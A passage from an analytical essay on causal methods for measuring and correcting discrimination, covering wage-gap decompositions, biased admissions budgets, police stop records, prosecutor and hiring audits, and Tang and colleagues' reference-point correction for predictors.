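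Their main proposal is to estimate how much of a racial gap would remain if racial groups had the same distribution of socioeconomic status, such as income and education. This does not involve changing anyone's race. In their *Rejoinder* (2014) to two commentaries, they add that the interpretation depends on whether researchers adjust for status early or later in life. In the lending example, the gap would disappear if minority families were as likely as majority families to hold wealth, and researchers would not have to decide whether the applicant's race caused her family's position.

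Health researchers disagree about that question. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* says socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder because of earlier history. But it also quotes Kaufman and Cooper, who treat all measured social status as "downstream" of race, since race is fixed first. However, something can come first without being a cause. The bank applicant's race was fixed before anyone measured her family's present wealth, but it did not influence that wealth.

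### What would close the gap?

*Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (Jackson and VanderWeele, 2017) applies this approach to the wages of black and white men in the United States. The men were aged 14 to 22 in 1979, and the wages are from 2006 or 2007. The gap in log wages was 0.41, so a typical black man earned about a third less than a typical white man.

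In their causal graph, slavery and the segregation laws known as Jim Crow influence the circumstances into which black and white children are born. As in the lending example, childhood status therefore affects wages without lying on a causal path from the child's own race. Test scores, which stand for education, depend both on race and on childhood status. Jackson and VanderWeele considered four hypothetical changes for black men:

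| Change | Gap before | Gap after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same childhood status as white men | 0.41 | 0.30 | 26% |
| Same test scores as white men of the same childhood status | 0.30 | 0.11 | 65% |
| Same test scores as white men overall | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |
| Same childhood status and test scores | 0.41 | 0.11 | 74% |

The second row shows what a standard analysis of the path through test scores measures. It starts from a smaller gap because it compares only men with the same childhood status. A poor black child would get the scores of a poor white child, which may still be low, so any difference in scores that comes from black children being poorer would remain.

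The third row removes the whole difference in test scores, whatever its source. Giving black men the scores of white men with the same childhood status reduces the gap by 0.19. Equalising childhood status would reduce it by 0.11, of which about three quarters, or 0.08, comes through test scores. Adding the 0.19 and the 0.08 gives 0.27, or 66% of the original gap.

This suggests that a remedy need not target the original discrimination. Better schooling might prevent much of Jim Crow's effect on wages, even though no one can undo Jim Crow itself. But the remaining gap of 0.14 is a rough estimate. Its standard error is 0.10, so the true gap could be close to zero or above 0.3. The calculation also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both test scores and wages, and Jackson and VanderWeele stress that the result depends on the kind of educational change one imagines.

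We can use these figures to work out what would reduce a gap, but not who is responsible for it. The 26% would be the same if black families had been poorer for some reason other than slavery and segregation.

They also involve moral choices. *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) separates "allowable" factors, which help define the disparity, from "non-allowable" ones, which researchers need only for estimating a causal effect. Health reports usually adjust for age and sex, for example, but some methods adjust for every factor needed for the estimate, whether or not differences in those factors are acceptable. The same choice arises for COMPAS, where most of the 2.6-point spurious effect would not count as a disparity if we treated age as allowable.

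### What each answer costs

The answers differ most clearly when we compare the two possible histories behind the bank's records. The table gives the size of each effect in percentage points:

| What the auditor measures | Lenders discriminated against the parents | The parents arrived with little money |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the applicant's race | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the parents' race | 30 | 0 |
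| Spurious effect | 30 | 30 |
| Effect of race in the wider sense | 30 | 30 if race includes the family's origins, otherwise 0 |

Treating the parents' race as the protected attribute is the best way to determine whether past discrimination caused today's gap. But the auditor needs evidence about people who are not in the bank's records and may have died long ago. Historical studies of lending may provide this for whole groups, but seldom for a particular family. A rejected applicant would often have to settle for a probability, such as the 43% calculated earlier.

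The spurious effect is much easier to measure, and it is a good way to find gaps that an ordinary path-specific audit would miss. But it mixes the effects of past discrimination with those of migration, age and anything else that differs between groups. Measuring it also depends on correctly identifying which variables the protected attribute influences.

The wider definition of race fits the common view that people whose parents suffered racial discrimination are disadvantaged by race. But the size of the effect then depends on how much we include in race, and we can no longer separate the parts. I would not expect two auditors to include the same things.

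On the mechanism view, the fault in the first history is in the equation for family wealth, because lenders responded to the parents' race. The auditor needs the same historical evidence to find it, but does not have to decide whose race it was. This does not settle whether the bank may keep using family wealth, which could be a good predictor of an applicant's ability to repay.

Silva discusses a similar case, a loan to someone whose business is more likely to fail because the local community is prejudiced. He suggests that society could share the risk, for instance through public funds, charitable funds, or tax incentives for banks. The same arrangement would suit the lending example, because the bank did not discriminate against the parents and the applicant is not responsible for her family's lack of wealth.

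## What if the bias lies in an institution's policy or in how cases enter the data?

The lenders who refused mortgages to minority parents decided on one family at a time. An institution can also disadvantage a group through a decision that isn't about any particular person, such as how many students each university department can admit.

### A budget cut aimed at women

Suppose a university has two departments, education and physics, with 100 applicants and 50 places each. Education attracts 80 women and 20 men, and physics attracts 20 women and 80 men. Both departments ignore sex when they admit applicants. The administration then cuts education to 20 places because so many women apply there.

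| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Education, 20 places | 16 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| Physics, 50 places | 10 of 20 | 40 of 80 |
| Both | 26 of 100 | 44 of 100 |

Each department still treats men and women alike, so sex has no direct effect on admission. The gap of 18 percentage points comes entirely through the choice of department. Women are 60 points more likely than men to apply to education, where the chance of admission is now 30 points lower than in physics, so the gap is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

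As with the English department in the earlier example, labelling the whole path fair or unfair does not show which link is at fault. The label covers both the budget cut and the applicants' choices, so we cannot object to the cut without also objecting to the choices.

Weinberger discusses a general version of this problem. The philosopher Lauren Ross treats social constraints as causes that interact with other causes, as when someone wants to go to work but there is no bus. But interaction in a causal model is symmetric, so we can't tell from the model alone which cause is the constraint. Weinberger warns that focusing on individual responsibility may be ineffective and may blame the victims. Advising women to apply to physics would do both, since the administration could respond by cutting physics instead.

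The administration now responds to the number of women who apply, but a model of individual applicants has no variable for that number. Its admission equation contains the applicant's own sex, her department and her other characteristics, and the number of places is fixed in it.

If we change one applicant to the education department from female to male, the department has 79 female applicants instead of 80, and the administration still makes the same cut. So no woman would have had a better chance in education as a man, even though the department would have kept its places if most of its applicants had been men.

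To represent the policy, we need a model of departments instead of people. Let W be the share of women among a department's applicants, Q the legitimate reasons for giving it more or fewer places, and B its number of places:

B = h(W, Q, U)

The mechanism is biased if it responds to W. This is again a causal path, but it starts at a characteristic of the department. We couldn't estimate the effect from two departments in one year. With budgets for many departments over many years, we could check whether places fell after the share of women rose, compared with similar departments where the share did not rise. From the admissions figures alone, we couldn't tell whether the administration had cut education because of its share of women or because its graduates could not find work.

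The remedies also differ:

| Remedy | Women admitted | Men admitted | Places needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 44% | 70 |
| Treat women as men along the department path | 44% | 44% | 88 |
| Equalise admission rates within the reduced budget | 35% | 35% | 70 |
| Restore the budget | 50% | 50% | 100 |

Treating women as if they were men along the path would require 18 places that no longer exist. It would also not help the six men who lost places in education. Equalising the rates within the reduced budget would take nine places from men, and the administration would keep its savings.

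Regional school funding, one of the social conditions that Tang and colleagues discuss, can raise the same difficulty. If a state gives a district less money because many minority families live there, the fault is in the funding formula, and the state can correct it without deciding what each child would have achieved as a member of another race.

### When officers decide who appears in the records

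The admissions figures include everyone who applied, whereas police records of stops omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that bias in deciding whom to stop can hide bias in what happens after the stop.

Suppose officers stop white civilians only in serious situations, such as a suspected assault, but also stop black civilians in minor ones:

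| Stops | Number | Uses of force | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White civilians, all serious | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Black civilians, serious | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Black civilians, minor | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Black civilians, all | 300 | 50 | 17% |

Officers use force against black civilians more often in serious situations, and they would not have made the 200 minor stops if the civilians had been white. If white civilians had been in the same 300 situations, officers would have used force about 30 times instead of 50, so race accounts for 20 of the 50 uses of force, or 40%. Comparing 30% with 17% misses this effect and makes officers seem gentler with black civilians.

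Race affects the use of force directly and indirectly, through the decision to stop someone. If the data include only stops, race has already affected who is in them. Knox and colleagues distinguish situations in which officers would stop anyone from those in which they would stop only a minority civilian. If officers never single out white civilians, all the white people in the records come from situations in which anyone would have been stopped, but the black people come from both kinds.

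For black civilians who were stopped, we can correct the comparison if we know ρ, the share of their stops that would not have happened to a white person:

Effect of race = (black rate of force − white rate of force) + ρ × white rate of force

In the example, this is (16.7 − 30) + 2/3 × 30 = 6.7 percentage points, or 20 uses of force in 300 stops. The simple comparison assumes that officers would have used force on white people at the usual 30% rate in the minor situations too. The last term corrects for this, because officers would not have stopped white people in those situations.

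However, ρ cannot be determined from police records. In this example, the effect would be −3.3 points if ρ were one third, and zero if ρ were about 44%. Knox and colleagues show that almost any value is consistent with records of stops alone.

If the data recorded how serious each situation was, that would help with the comparison of 40% and 30%, but there would still be no white civilians to compare with the people in minor stops. In real encounters, officers' suspicion and sense of threat can also affect whether they stop someone and whether they use force. Analysts can seldom measure that suspicion or sense of threat reliably.

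Knox and colleagues applied the correction to about 5 million pedestrian stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had studied earlier. They estimated ρ from two other analyses of the city's stops:

- One compared stops with earlier arrests for each racial group and implied that 32% of stops of black civilians were discriminatory.
- The other found that stops of white people turned up evidence of the suspected crime more often than stops of black people in similar circumstances, which suggests that officers needed less reason to stop a black person. It implied a ρ of at least 34%.

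Officers used force against black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in this period. Without the correction, about 10% of these uses of force would not have happened if the civilians had been white. With it, the share is 39%, or about 307,000. The correction also raises the estimate for pushing Hispanic suspects against a wall from 2.4 to at least 22 additional cases per 1,000 stops. The article's text gave the higher number as 26, which an *Erratum* (2020) corrected. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report in *Corrigendum* that a coding error made them use 35% instead of 32% for black civilians in one table, but that this changed the results only slightly.

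The corrected estimates rest on four assumptions:

- Officers record every encounter in which they use force.
- They never stop a white person in a situation where they would have ignored a minority civilian.
- Force is at least as likely in situations where they would stop anyone as in those where they would stop only a minority civilian.
- After adjusting for the recorded circumstances, officers meet white and minority civilians in comparable situations.

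The last assumption is the hardest to accept, and it can't be tested without data on people whom officers did not stop. If encounters with minority civilians were more dangerous in ways that the records do not capture, 39% would be too high. But Fryer's comparison relies on a similar assumption, and also on officers being unbiased when they decide whom to stop. The correction is therefore an improvement even if the exact percentage is doubtful.

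Better data would help more. Knox and colleagues suggest using highway cameras to photograph passing cars, whether or not police stop them, and linking the pictures to police records. Suppose similar data in our example showed that officers had ignored white civilians in 200 minor situations. Each group would then have 300 encounters, and we could directly compare 50 uses of force with 30.

Even this design takes the deployment of officers as given. If a police force doubled its patrols in black neighbourhoods, officers might meet twice as many black civilians and use force 100 times instead of 50. The rate of force per encounter would stay the same, so the measured effect of race would not change. Like the university's budget, deployment is a decision about places that harms people without depending on any one person's race.

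### What we can still learn about a later decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, agree that it is hard to measure discrimination in officers' use of force, where the same person often makes both decisions. But they argue that biased arrests need not prevent us from measuring discrimination by a prosecutor who later decides whether to bring charges.

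Their argument depends on timing. An arrest happens after an officer perceives someone's race but before the prosecutor does. We can therefore take the arrested people as given and ask whether the prosecutor would have treated them differently if the files had described them as being of another race:

E[Y(black) − Y(white) | arrested]

Here Y is the charging decision, and the race in brackets is the one the prosecutor perceives. In form, this is a controlled direct effect with the arrest held fixed. We can estimate it from the files under two conditions:

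- **Subset ignorability.** Among arrested people with the same recorded case details, the race the prosecutor perceives is unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide under either description. This fails if, say, prosecutors see witness statements that the analyst does not, and such statements are more common in white suspects' cases.
- **Overlap.** Every kind of case includes some black and some white suspects.

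The analyst then compares charging rates within each kind of case and averages the differences, giving more weight to the more common kinds.

Gaebler and colleagues tested this in simulations with 25 combinations of bias by officers and prosecutors. The estimates were accurate however biased the arrests were, provided the analyst had everything the prosecutor used, but were too low when the analyst lacked the officer's report. In the simulation, black people who had been arrested were less likely to have been seen dealing drugs, and the reports partly reflected this. An unbiased prosecutor would therefore have charged them less often, so similar charging rates across races concealed bias.

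They also examined felony arrests in a large US county from 2013 to 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of 14,686 black suspects and 50% of 11,232 white suspects. When they adjusted for criminal history, alleged offence and other details, the charging rate was 0.8 percentage points lower for black suspects than for white suspects, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher.

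This is fairly good evidence against a large racial bias in these charging decisions, but the data lacked some information that prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence. In an extreme case, a missing factor as informative as all the recorded details except the alleged offence could have hidden an effect of more than 13 points.

The result also covers only bias that prosecutors added. Among 1,637 drug possession cases, they charged black and white suspects at nearly identical rates, but 62% of those charged were black, far above the black share of the county's population. If police had arrested people unfairly, the group charged would have reflected that unfairness even if prosecutors treated every suspect alike.

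The same is true of biased reports. Suppose officers describe 50% of black suspects and 30% of white suspects as violent, although the two groups behaved the same way. The prosecutor ignores race and charges 80% of suspects described as violent and 20% of the others. As a result, 50% of black suspects and 38% of white suspects are charged. Gaebler and colleagues' measure would correctly be zero for the prosecutor, although the suspects' behaviour does not explain the 12-point gap.

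This makes the disagreement with Knox and colleagues smaller than it looks. Knox and colleagues want to know how race changed the whole encounter, including whether it happened, while Gaebler and colleagues isolate its effect on one later decision. Neither starting point is the true beginning, because, as Gaebler and colleagues point out, an analysis could always go back further, to the decision to patrol a neighbourhood or even to the race of a suspect's parents.

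### Bias in the information an evaluator receives

Three economists have developed a way to measure the part of the gap that an audit of the prosecutor would miss. Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, study how discrimination in other decisions contributes to a gap in the decision under examination. In a 2024 draft, from which the definitions and figures here come, Bohren and colleagues distinguish three quantities:

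- Direct discrimination is the difference in how an evaluator treats members of two groups who come with the same information.
- Systemic discrimination is the difference that arises because people elsewhere discriminated, and so changed the information the evaluator sees or the person's actual abilities.
- Total discrimination is the average difference in treatment between members of the two groups who had the same qualifications at a chosen starting point.

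In the example of the biased reports, the prosecutor's direct discrimination is zero, and systemic and total discrimination are both 12 points.

Systemic discrimination can distort the information an employer has about a worker, as when a biased reference makes her look less capable than she is. It can also reduce her ability, as when she is refused training. An employer who knows about the bias in a reference may be able to allow for it. But if the lack of training has made her worse at the job, reading her application more accurately will not solve the problem.

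The evaluator may also correct for only part of the bias. Bohren and colleagues give the example of a nurse who records patients' medical histories and a doctor who uses the notes to decide whom to screen for cancer. The following numbers are invented. Among patients with the same history, the nurse describes 60% of white patients' histories and 40% of black patients' histories as serious. The doctor suspects this, and screens black patients a little more often for any given description:

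| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Screened if the notes say "serious" | 80% | 85% |
| Screened otherwise | 30% | 35% |
| Screened overall | 60% | 55% |

The doctor's direct discrimination favours black patients by five points, but the nurse's notes put them at a ten-point disadvantage. An audit that gave the doctor identical notes would therefore correctly find a five-point bias against white patients, while one that started with the nurse would correctly find a five-point gap against black patients.

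The path criterion can detect this too, because race affects screening through the notes. An auditor who considered only the direct path unfair would object to the doctor's partial correction and ignore the nurse. Bohren and colleagues add a way to separate what the nurse did from differences in patients' prior histories.

That separation requires choosing where to start. In their example, another researcher compares patients who have the same true cancer status and finds a larger gap, partly because black patients are less likely to know whether their parents or grandparents had cancer. Deciding whether to count that difference is a judgement much like deciding which paths are unfair.

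### Two experiments on hiring

Sending employers invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name is a good way to measure direct discrimination, but it removes any differences that earlier discrimination would have produced. Bohren and colleagues' "iterated audit" accounts for those differences by measuring discrimination at each stage, and then how the result of one stage affects the next.

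Their first experiment sent invented applications to US automotive firms and examined two rounds of hiring:

1. Among applicants without experience, those with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively black names, a difference of 90%.
2. One previous job raised an applicant's chance of a callback by 10 points, or 50%.
3. Among applicants with that experience, the racial gap was 4 points.

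To estimate how the first gap would affect people's experience, they counted local job openings and surveyed hiring managers about how often callbacks led to jobs. They concluded that about half of the total discrimination in the second round was systemic. An audit that compared only applicants with the same experience would have missed that half.

These figures do not describe a typical employer, because Bohren and colleagues chose firms where an earlier study had found especially large racial gaps. The systemic half also depends on the survey of managers, so it is less certain than the callback gaps. But the experiment shows how a small gap among experienced applicants can coexist with a large barrier to getting experience.

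The number of local openings matters as well. Systemic discrimination was lower where there were very few or very many. A simple calculation shows why this can happen. Suppose each application gives a white applicant a 20% chance of a first job and a black applicant a 10% chance:

| Applications | White applicants with a first job | Black applicants with a first job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
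| 7 | 79% | 52% | 27 points |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 99% | About 1 point |

The employers' bias is the same in all three rows. Hardly anyone gets experience when there are few openings, and almost everyone eventually does when there are many. Bohren and colleagues suggest aiming policy at places with a moderate number of openings.

The second experiment concerned letters of recommendation. Bohren and colleagues gave invented résumés male or female names and had a language model write letters based on them. The letters for men and women differed in their language. Real hiring managers then assessed three sets of applications, with incentives to judge them carefully:

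| Set | Name | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Generated for a male candidate |
| B | Female | Generated for a male candidate |
| C | Female | Generated for a female candidate |

The difference between A and B measures direct discrimination by the managers, and the difference between B and C measures the effect of the letters. Managers assigned 21% higher wages to applicants in set A than to applicants in set C, and were substantially more likely to want to hire the applicants in set A. The differences between A and B were too small to be statistically significant, so nearly all of the disadvantage came from the letters.

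Because a language model wrote the letters, the experiment does not measure how large the effect would be with letters from real professors or managers, although earlier research has found gender differences in those too. The results suggest that hiding applicants' names from hiring managers would achieve little if the letters stayed the same. The employer could ask referees for more standardised information, or whoever writes the letters could correct how they describe women.

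The university's budget cut is harder to fit into this framework. In Bohren and colleagues' model, every decision is an evaluation of a particular person, and they leave out interactions between workers for simplicity. Researchers running an iterated audit could send the education department any number of applications with male and female names and still find no discrimination, because the administration based the cut on the total number of women who applied.

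## Can a biased mechanism be corrected directly?

When people know what a fair version of a mechanism looks like, Tang and colleagues replace the biased mechanism with it. For example, the university can undo its budget cut because people know how many places the education department had before. Likewise, an employer can delete an accent penalty or stop giving points for height.

Often nobody knows what the corrected mechanism should be. A bank may accept that its past decisions responded unfairly to marital status without knowing how a fair lender would have decided each case. In such cases, Tang and colleagues keep the biased mechanism but control its inputs.

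### How reference points work

The method starts from a causal graph and has five steps:

1. Mark the arrows that people consider unfair.
2. Use past records to fit an equation for each variable from its direct causes, with no fairness constraint. The equations then describe the process as it is, faults included.
3. Choose a fixed value for each marked arrow, called a reference point. Feed it into the equation at the end of that arrow, in place of each person's own value.
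4. Work through the variables in causal order. If a reference point has changed a variable, pass on the recalculated value. All other inputs keep their recorded values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different reference points, and keep those that give the least advantaged people the highest average prediction.

Tang and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 the value instantiation rule. In the example of the interviewers who gave men two extra points and took six off for an accent, suppose the rest of the score is 50 plus a skills test result, T. The employer marks the arrows from sex and accent, and enters "man" and "no accent" into the equation for everyone, so the score becomes 52 + T. A woman with the accent and a test result of 3 goes from 47 to 55, the same as anyone else with that result.

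If the employer fed in "woman" and "accent" instead, everyone would score 44 + T. Applicants would rank in the same order, so the choice of reference points would make no difference if the employer hires the top ten, but it would matter a lot if the employer hires everyone with at least 50 points.

Tang and colleagues trace the method through a larger process, in which the protected attribute A and another characteristic C influence the outcome Y through four other variables. They mark five arrows as unfair: A → X₂, X₁ → X₄, and the arrows from A, X₁ and X₂ to Y. Nothing unfair happens to X₁, so it keeps its recorded value. The rest are recalculated in order:

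| Variable | What goes into its equation |
|---|---|
| X₂ | Reference point for A, recorded C and X₁ |
| X₃ | Recorded C, recalculated X₂ |
| X₄ | Reference point for X₁, recalculated X₂ |
| Y | Separate reference points for A, X₁ and X₂, recalculated X₃ and X₄ |

The arrow X₁ → X₄ involves neither the protected attribute nor the outcome. For example, X₁ could be height and X₄ a manager's rating of leadership. To correct this arrow, the equation for the rating uses the same height for everyone. The equation for X₂ still uses each person's real height, because nobody objects to the arrow from height to X₂, and the equation for Y may use a third value. The reference point is therefore set for each arrow rather than for each variable. The correction benefits short men as well as short women.

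### Arrows and paths

In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (2014), Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen call this kind of change an edge intervention, because it sets a variable to a value along one arrow (or "edge") only. In their example, if smoking caused heart disease only through nicotine, switching to nicotine-free cigarettes would reduce a smoker's risk of heart disease as much as quitting, but the other effects of smoking would remain.

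We have already used edge interventions to define direct and indirect effects. In the hiring example, Y(1, M(0)) sends "man" into the equation for the score and "woman" into the equation for experience. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is technically the same operation, but they use it to make a new prediction instead of measuring an effect.

Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also define path interventions, which set a variable's value along a whole chain of arrows. These can express everything that edge interventions can, and more. They can also start at any variable, so the fairness definitions, not the mathematics, tie unfair paths to the protected attribute.

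The difference matters when a fair and an unfair path divide. In an earlier example, the employer could fairly reward experience but not the certificates that come from it. Suppose each year of experience brings one certificate, and a woman has four years but would have had five as a man. A path-level correction gives her one more certificate and no more experience. Neither of the obvious arrow-level corrections can do that:

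- Marking sex → experience gives her the certificate but also the extra year.
- Marking experience → certificates gives everyone the certificates that go with some fixed amount of experience, such as five years. She gains one, but somebody with fourteen years loses nine, even if that difference has nothing to do with sex.

Only a path-level correction can pick out the part of a difference that comes from sex and follow it along one route. But this is also the case where records cannot tell us what the correction should be. According to *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2017), we can always calculate the results of edge interventions from records if the background factors of different variables are independent, which isn't true of path interventions. (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen point out that we cannot fully test this assumption even by experiment, because it concerns how the same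 person would respond to two conflicting treatments.)

I think the loss is small if the fault is in the employer's rule for treating certificates, because the employer can then change that rule for everyone. The loss is more serious for someone who objects to the influence of certificates only when that influence originates in sex.

### Changes that nobody asked for

Tang and colleagues' main argument for their method is that limiting path-specific effects can damage parts of the process that nobody considered unfair. They call this "disguised procedural unfairness".

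They demonstrate this in the linear model from earlier, which has two mediators, M and L, and a separate cause, C. There are many ways to make the unfair effect of A zero. The approach of Kilbertus and colleagues requires A → Y to be zero, along with the total influence of M on Y, both direct and through L. Nabi and Shpitser's approach is satisfied if A → Y and A → M are zero. Tang and colleagues fitted three predictors to simulated data, two under the first approach and one under the second. The predictors changed the weight of C → Y by different amounts, although this arrow plays no part in the unfair effect and nobody had objected to it. If C is age, an attempt to remove the effect of sex could therefore change how much weight the predictor gives to age.

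*Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), by Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, gives an example of how this can happen. Reviewers score applicants who have degrees in either mathematics or statistics. They value both degrees at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and take one off for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A predictor trained on these scores without sex as an input learns to give mathematicians 5.6 points and statisticians 4.4, because degree is correlated with sex.

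The predictor looks like an improvement because the gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, but the effect of sex through the choice of degree rises from zero to 0.72. An auditor who considers that path fair will not object. Ashurst and colleagues call this increase a path-specific introduced effect. They warn that any method that constrains training to weaken an unfair path risks moving its effect to a fair path.

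Using reference points avoids this problem. If the fitted equation includes sex, it attributes the whole two-point gap to sex and none of it to the degree. Setting sex to "man" for everyone then gives every applicant 6 points.

In a linear model, we could get the same result by fitting all the weights and then deleting the unfair ones. Tang and colleagues reject this as a general solution because a neural network has no particular set of weights that corresponds to an arrow. They accept the alternative of limiting the unfair paths while requiring the fair ones to keep their original strength. This resembles the approach in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, where the two requirements were sometimes incompatible.

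The same difficulty affects reference points. Suppose again that an extra year of experience adds three points for a younger applicant and five for an older one. If we mark the arrow from age and feed in "young" for everyone, older applicants get only three points a year. This changes the value of their experience, although nobody considered the arrow from experience unfair. In an equation, the effect of one input can depend on another, so fixing one can change the effect of the rest, even though Tang and colleagues say that their rule leaves neutral components intact because each arrow is either marked or not.

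The method can also discard information about individuals. If we mark the arrow from sex to experience, the recalculated value is the fitted equation's prediction from the reference point. In the first hiring model this is men's average experience, so the method would treat a woman with four years and a woman with fourteen alike. Chiappa's correction avoids this by estimating each person's background factors, and it seems possible to combine the two methods.

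Tang and colleagues also count it as disguised procedural unfairness that earlier methods do not arrange inequalities to benefit the least advantaged. In their simulation, 40% of people belonged to the disadvantaged group. This group made up 43.9% of the people whom every predictor rejected at a high cutoff, but only 33.3% of those whom every predictor accepted at a low cutoff. This is weak evidence, because one of the predictors had no fairness constraint. The difference could also have come from arrows that nobody had marked, such as A → L.

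### The experiment on income

Tang and colleagues compared their method with Chiappa's on the Adult census data, where "approval" means a prediction that someone earns more than $50,000. They took women as the least advantaged group and treated the direct path from sex and the paths through marital status as possible sources of unfairness.

Chiappa's method lowered approval rates compared with an unconstrained predictor. Among women who earned less than $50,000, the rate was already very low and fell further. Reference points raised approval rates, in most cases by a lot. The changes are in percentage points:

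| Marked arrows | Reference points | Women, higher income | Men, higher income | Women, lower income | Men, lower income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | Male | +2.9 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| The above, and marital status → income | Female, married | +44.9 | +26.9 | +38.7 | +32.3 |
| The above, and marital status → work | Female, married, married | +44.2 | +27.1 | +39.1 | +32.8 |
| The above, and marital status → education | Male, married, married, single | +42.6 | +29.8 | +48.3 | +46.3 |

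In every row but the first, the method treats everyone as married in the equation for income. In the second and third rows, it also treats everyone as female, so helping women did not always mean treating them as men. In the last row, it treats everyone as married for work and income but as single for education.

I don't think the higher approval rates for women show that Tang and colleagues' method is better than Chiappa's. Their method is designed to find the values that raise women's predictions most, whereas Chiappa's tries to remove an unfair influence, which can raise or lower a prediction.

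The gains also include many wrong predictions. In the second row, the method newly predicts a high income for more than a third of low-income women and almost a third of low-income men. If a bank used these predictions to approve loans, it would have to lend to far more people or raise its cutoff. Raising the cutoff would remove much of the gain, because men gained too. Women gained more than men by 18 points among people with higher incomes and by 6 points among people with lower ones.

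### Removing bias or sharing out benefits?

Tang and colleagues base the search for favourable values on the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, from which they adapt two requirements. The first, that people with the same ability and willingness should have the same prospects, is a reason to neutralise the unfair arrows. The second, which Rawls called the difference principle, is that inequalities should be arranged to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. They use it to choose which values go into those arrows.

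One can accept the first requirement without the second. If marital status should not affect a decision, entering "single" for everyone removes its influence just as well as entering "married". Choosing "married" because it produces more approvals is a decision about how generous to be. There may be good reasons for that choice, but the mechanism's bias does not justify it. Somebody also has to decide who counts as least advantaged.

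A second experiment shows how odd the chosen values can be. Tang and colleagues used 2021 census data to predict which people on low incomes have public health insurance. The least advantaged were people with a disability or with difficulties in seeing, hearing or thinking. Some of the reference points were:

| Marked arrow | California | Florida | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex → income | Male | Female | Male |
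| Marital status → income | Married | Separated | Divorced |
| Schooling → insurance | Grade 5 | Grade 7 | Grade 5 |
| Hearing difficulty → employment | Without | Without | Without |
| Cognitive difficulty → employment | With | With | With |

Tang and colleagues infer from the last two rows that the process discriminates more against people with hearing difficulties than against people with cognitive difficulties. I don't find this convincing. The method picks the value that leads to the most predicted insurance, and people can qualify for public insurance because they are poor or out of work. A value that makes someone less likely to have a job may therefore count as favourable. I also doubt that a fair insurance system would treat everyone as having left school after Grade 5.

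The difference principle is a separate part of the method, and an employer could drop it. The employer could instead average the predictions over all values of the marked input, for example, or choose the values that keep the overall approval rate the same. Each choice would need its own justification.

### What the method takes for granted

Dropping the difference principle would still leave more basic assumptions in place, starting with the assumption that the graph is correct. *Causal Humility* applied three causal discovery procedures to the Adult data and found that some procedures recovered pathways relevant to fairness that others missed or left unresolved. The paper recommends recording such disagreements on a "Causal Card", along with the assumptions and omissions behind a fairness claim, so that institutions do not treat an analyst's tentative finding as firm.

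*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) compares two models of the same decisions, one with a direct arrow from gender and one without it. At a cutoff of 0.70, women's counterfactual chance of a favourable result was 15 points below men's in the model with the arrow and about 4 points above men's in the model without it. Someone who considers a direct effect of gender unfair may prefer the model without the arrow, but the paper stresses that this preference is a normative judgement.

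Tang and colleagues say that their method does not depend on whether the data identify a causal effect. The calculation itself does not, since we can feed any value into a fitted equation. But if a hidden factor affects both marital status and income, part of the fitted response to marital status is not causal. Fixing marital status in the equation removes that part as well as the influence of the marked arrow.

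The method also assumes modularity, and Tang and colleagues say it may not work in systems with feedback. In the simplified Berkeley case, lowering English's standard to engineering's would probably attract more applicants to English. With a fixed number of places, the department would have to raise its standard again, so the repair would not last.

### Unfairness that a predictor adds

So far the fault has been in the process that produced the records, but a predictor can also create a gap that is not in the records or widen an existing one.

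Ashurst and colleagues measure this by subtracting the gap between groups in the real outcomes from the gap in the predictions. In one example, 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass a hiring test. 80% of men and 20% of women are mathematicians, and the rest are statisticians, so the gap between men's and women's pass rates is 1.2 points. A predictor that outputs only "pass" or "fail" and is trained to maximize accuracy predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail, which widens the gap to 60 points.

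If the predictor reports a probability instead, the gap stays at 1.2 points. But reporting a probability doesn't always help. In another example, half of each sex passes a music exam, but the predictor uses only an earlier test that fails 10% of talented women and no talented men. Its predictions then average about 4 points lower for women.

Giving this predictor the applicant's sex removes the average gap, because the predictor can learn that failing the earlier test means less for a woman. Ashurst and colleagues prove that this works in general for the best possible predictor of probabilities. Here, including sex raises the prediction for women who failed the earlier test from about 10% to 14%, but lowers it for women who passed, from 90.5% to 90.3%.

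Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, combine this kind of comparison with causal paths. In their example, a company used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. A program learns these probabilities and hires anyone with a probability of at least 50%, so it hires every man and no woman. They define the "margin complement" as the decision minus the probability:

| | Probability | Decision | Margin complement |
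|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.51 | 1 | +0.49 |
| Women | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Gap | 0.02 | 1 | 0.98 |

Two of the 100 points come from the company's past decisions, and the cutoff adds the other 98. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that we can divide each of the direct, indirect and spurious effects in the same way. Under their assumptions, each effect is the same for the best probability score as for the real outcome, so anything extra comes from the cutoff.

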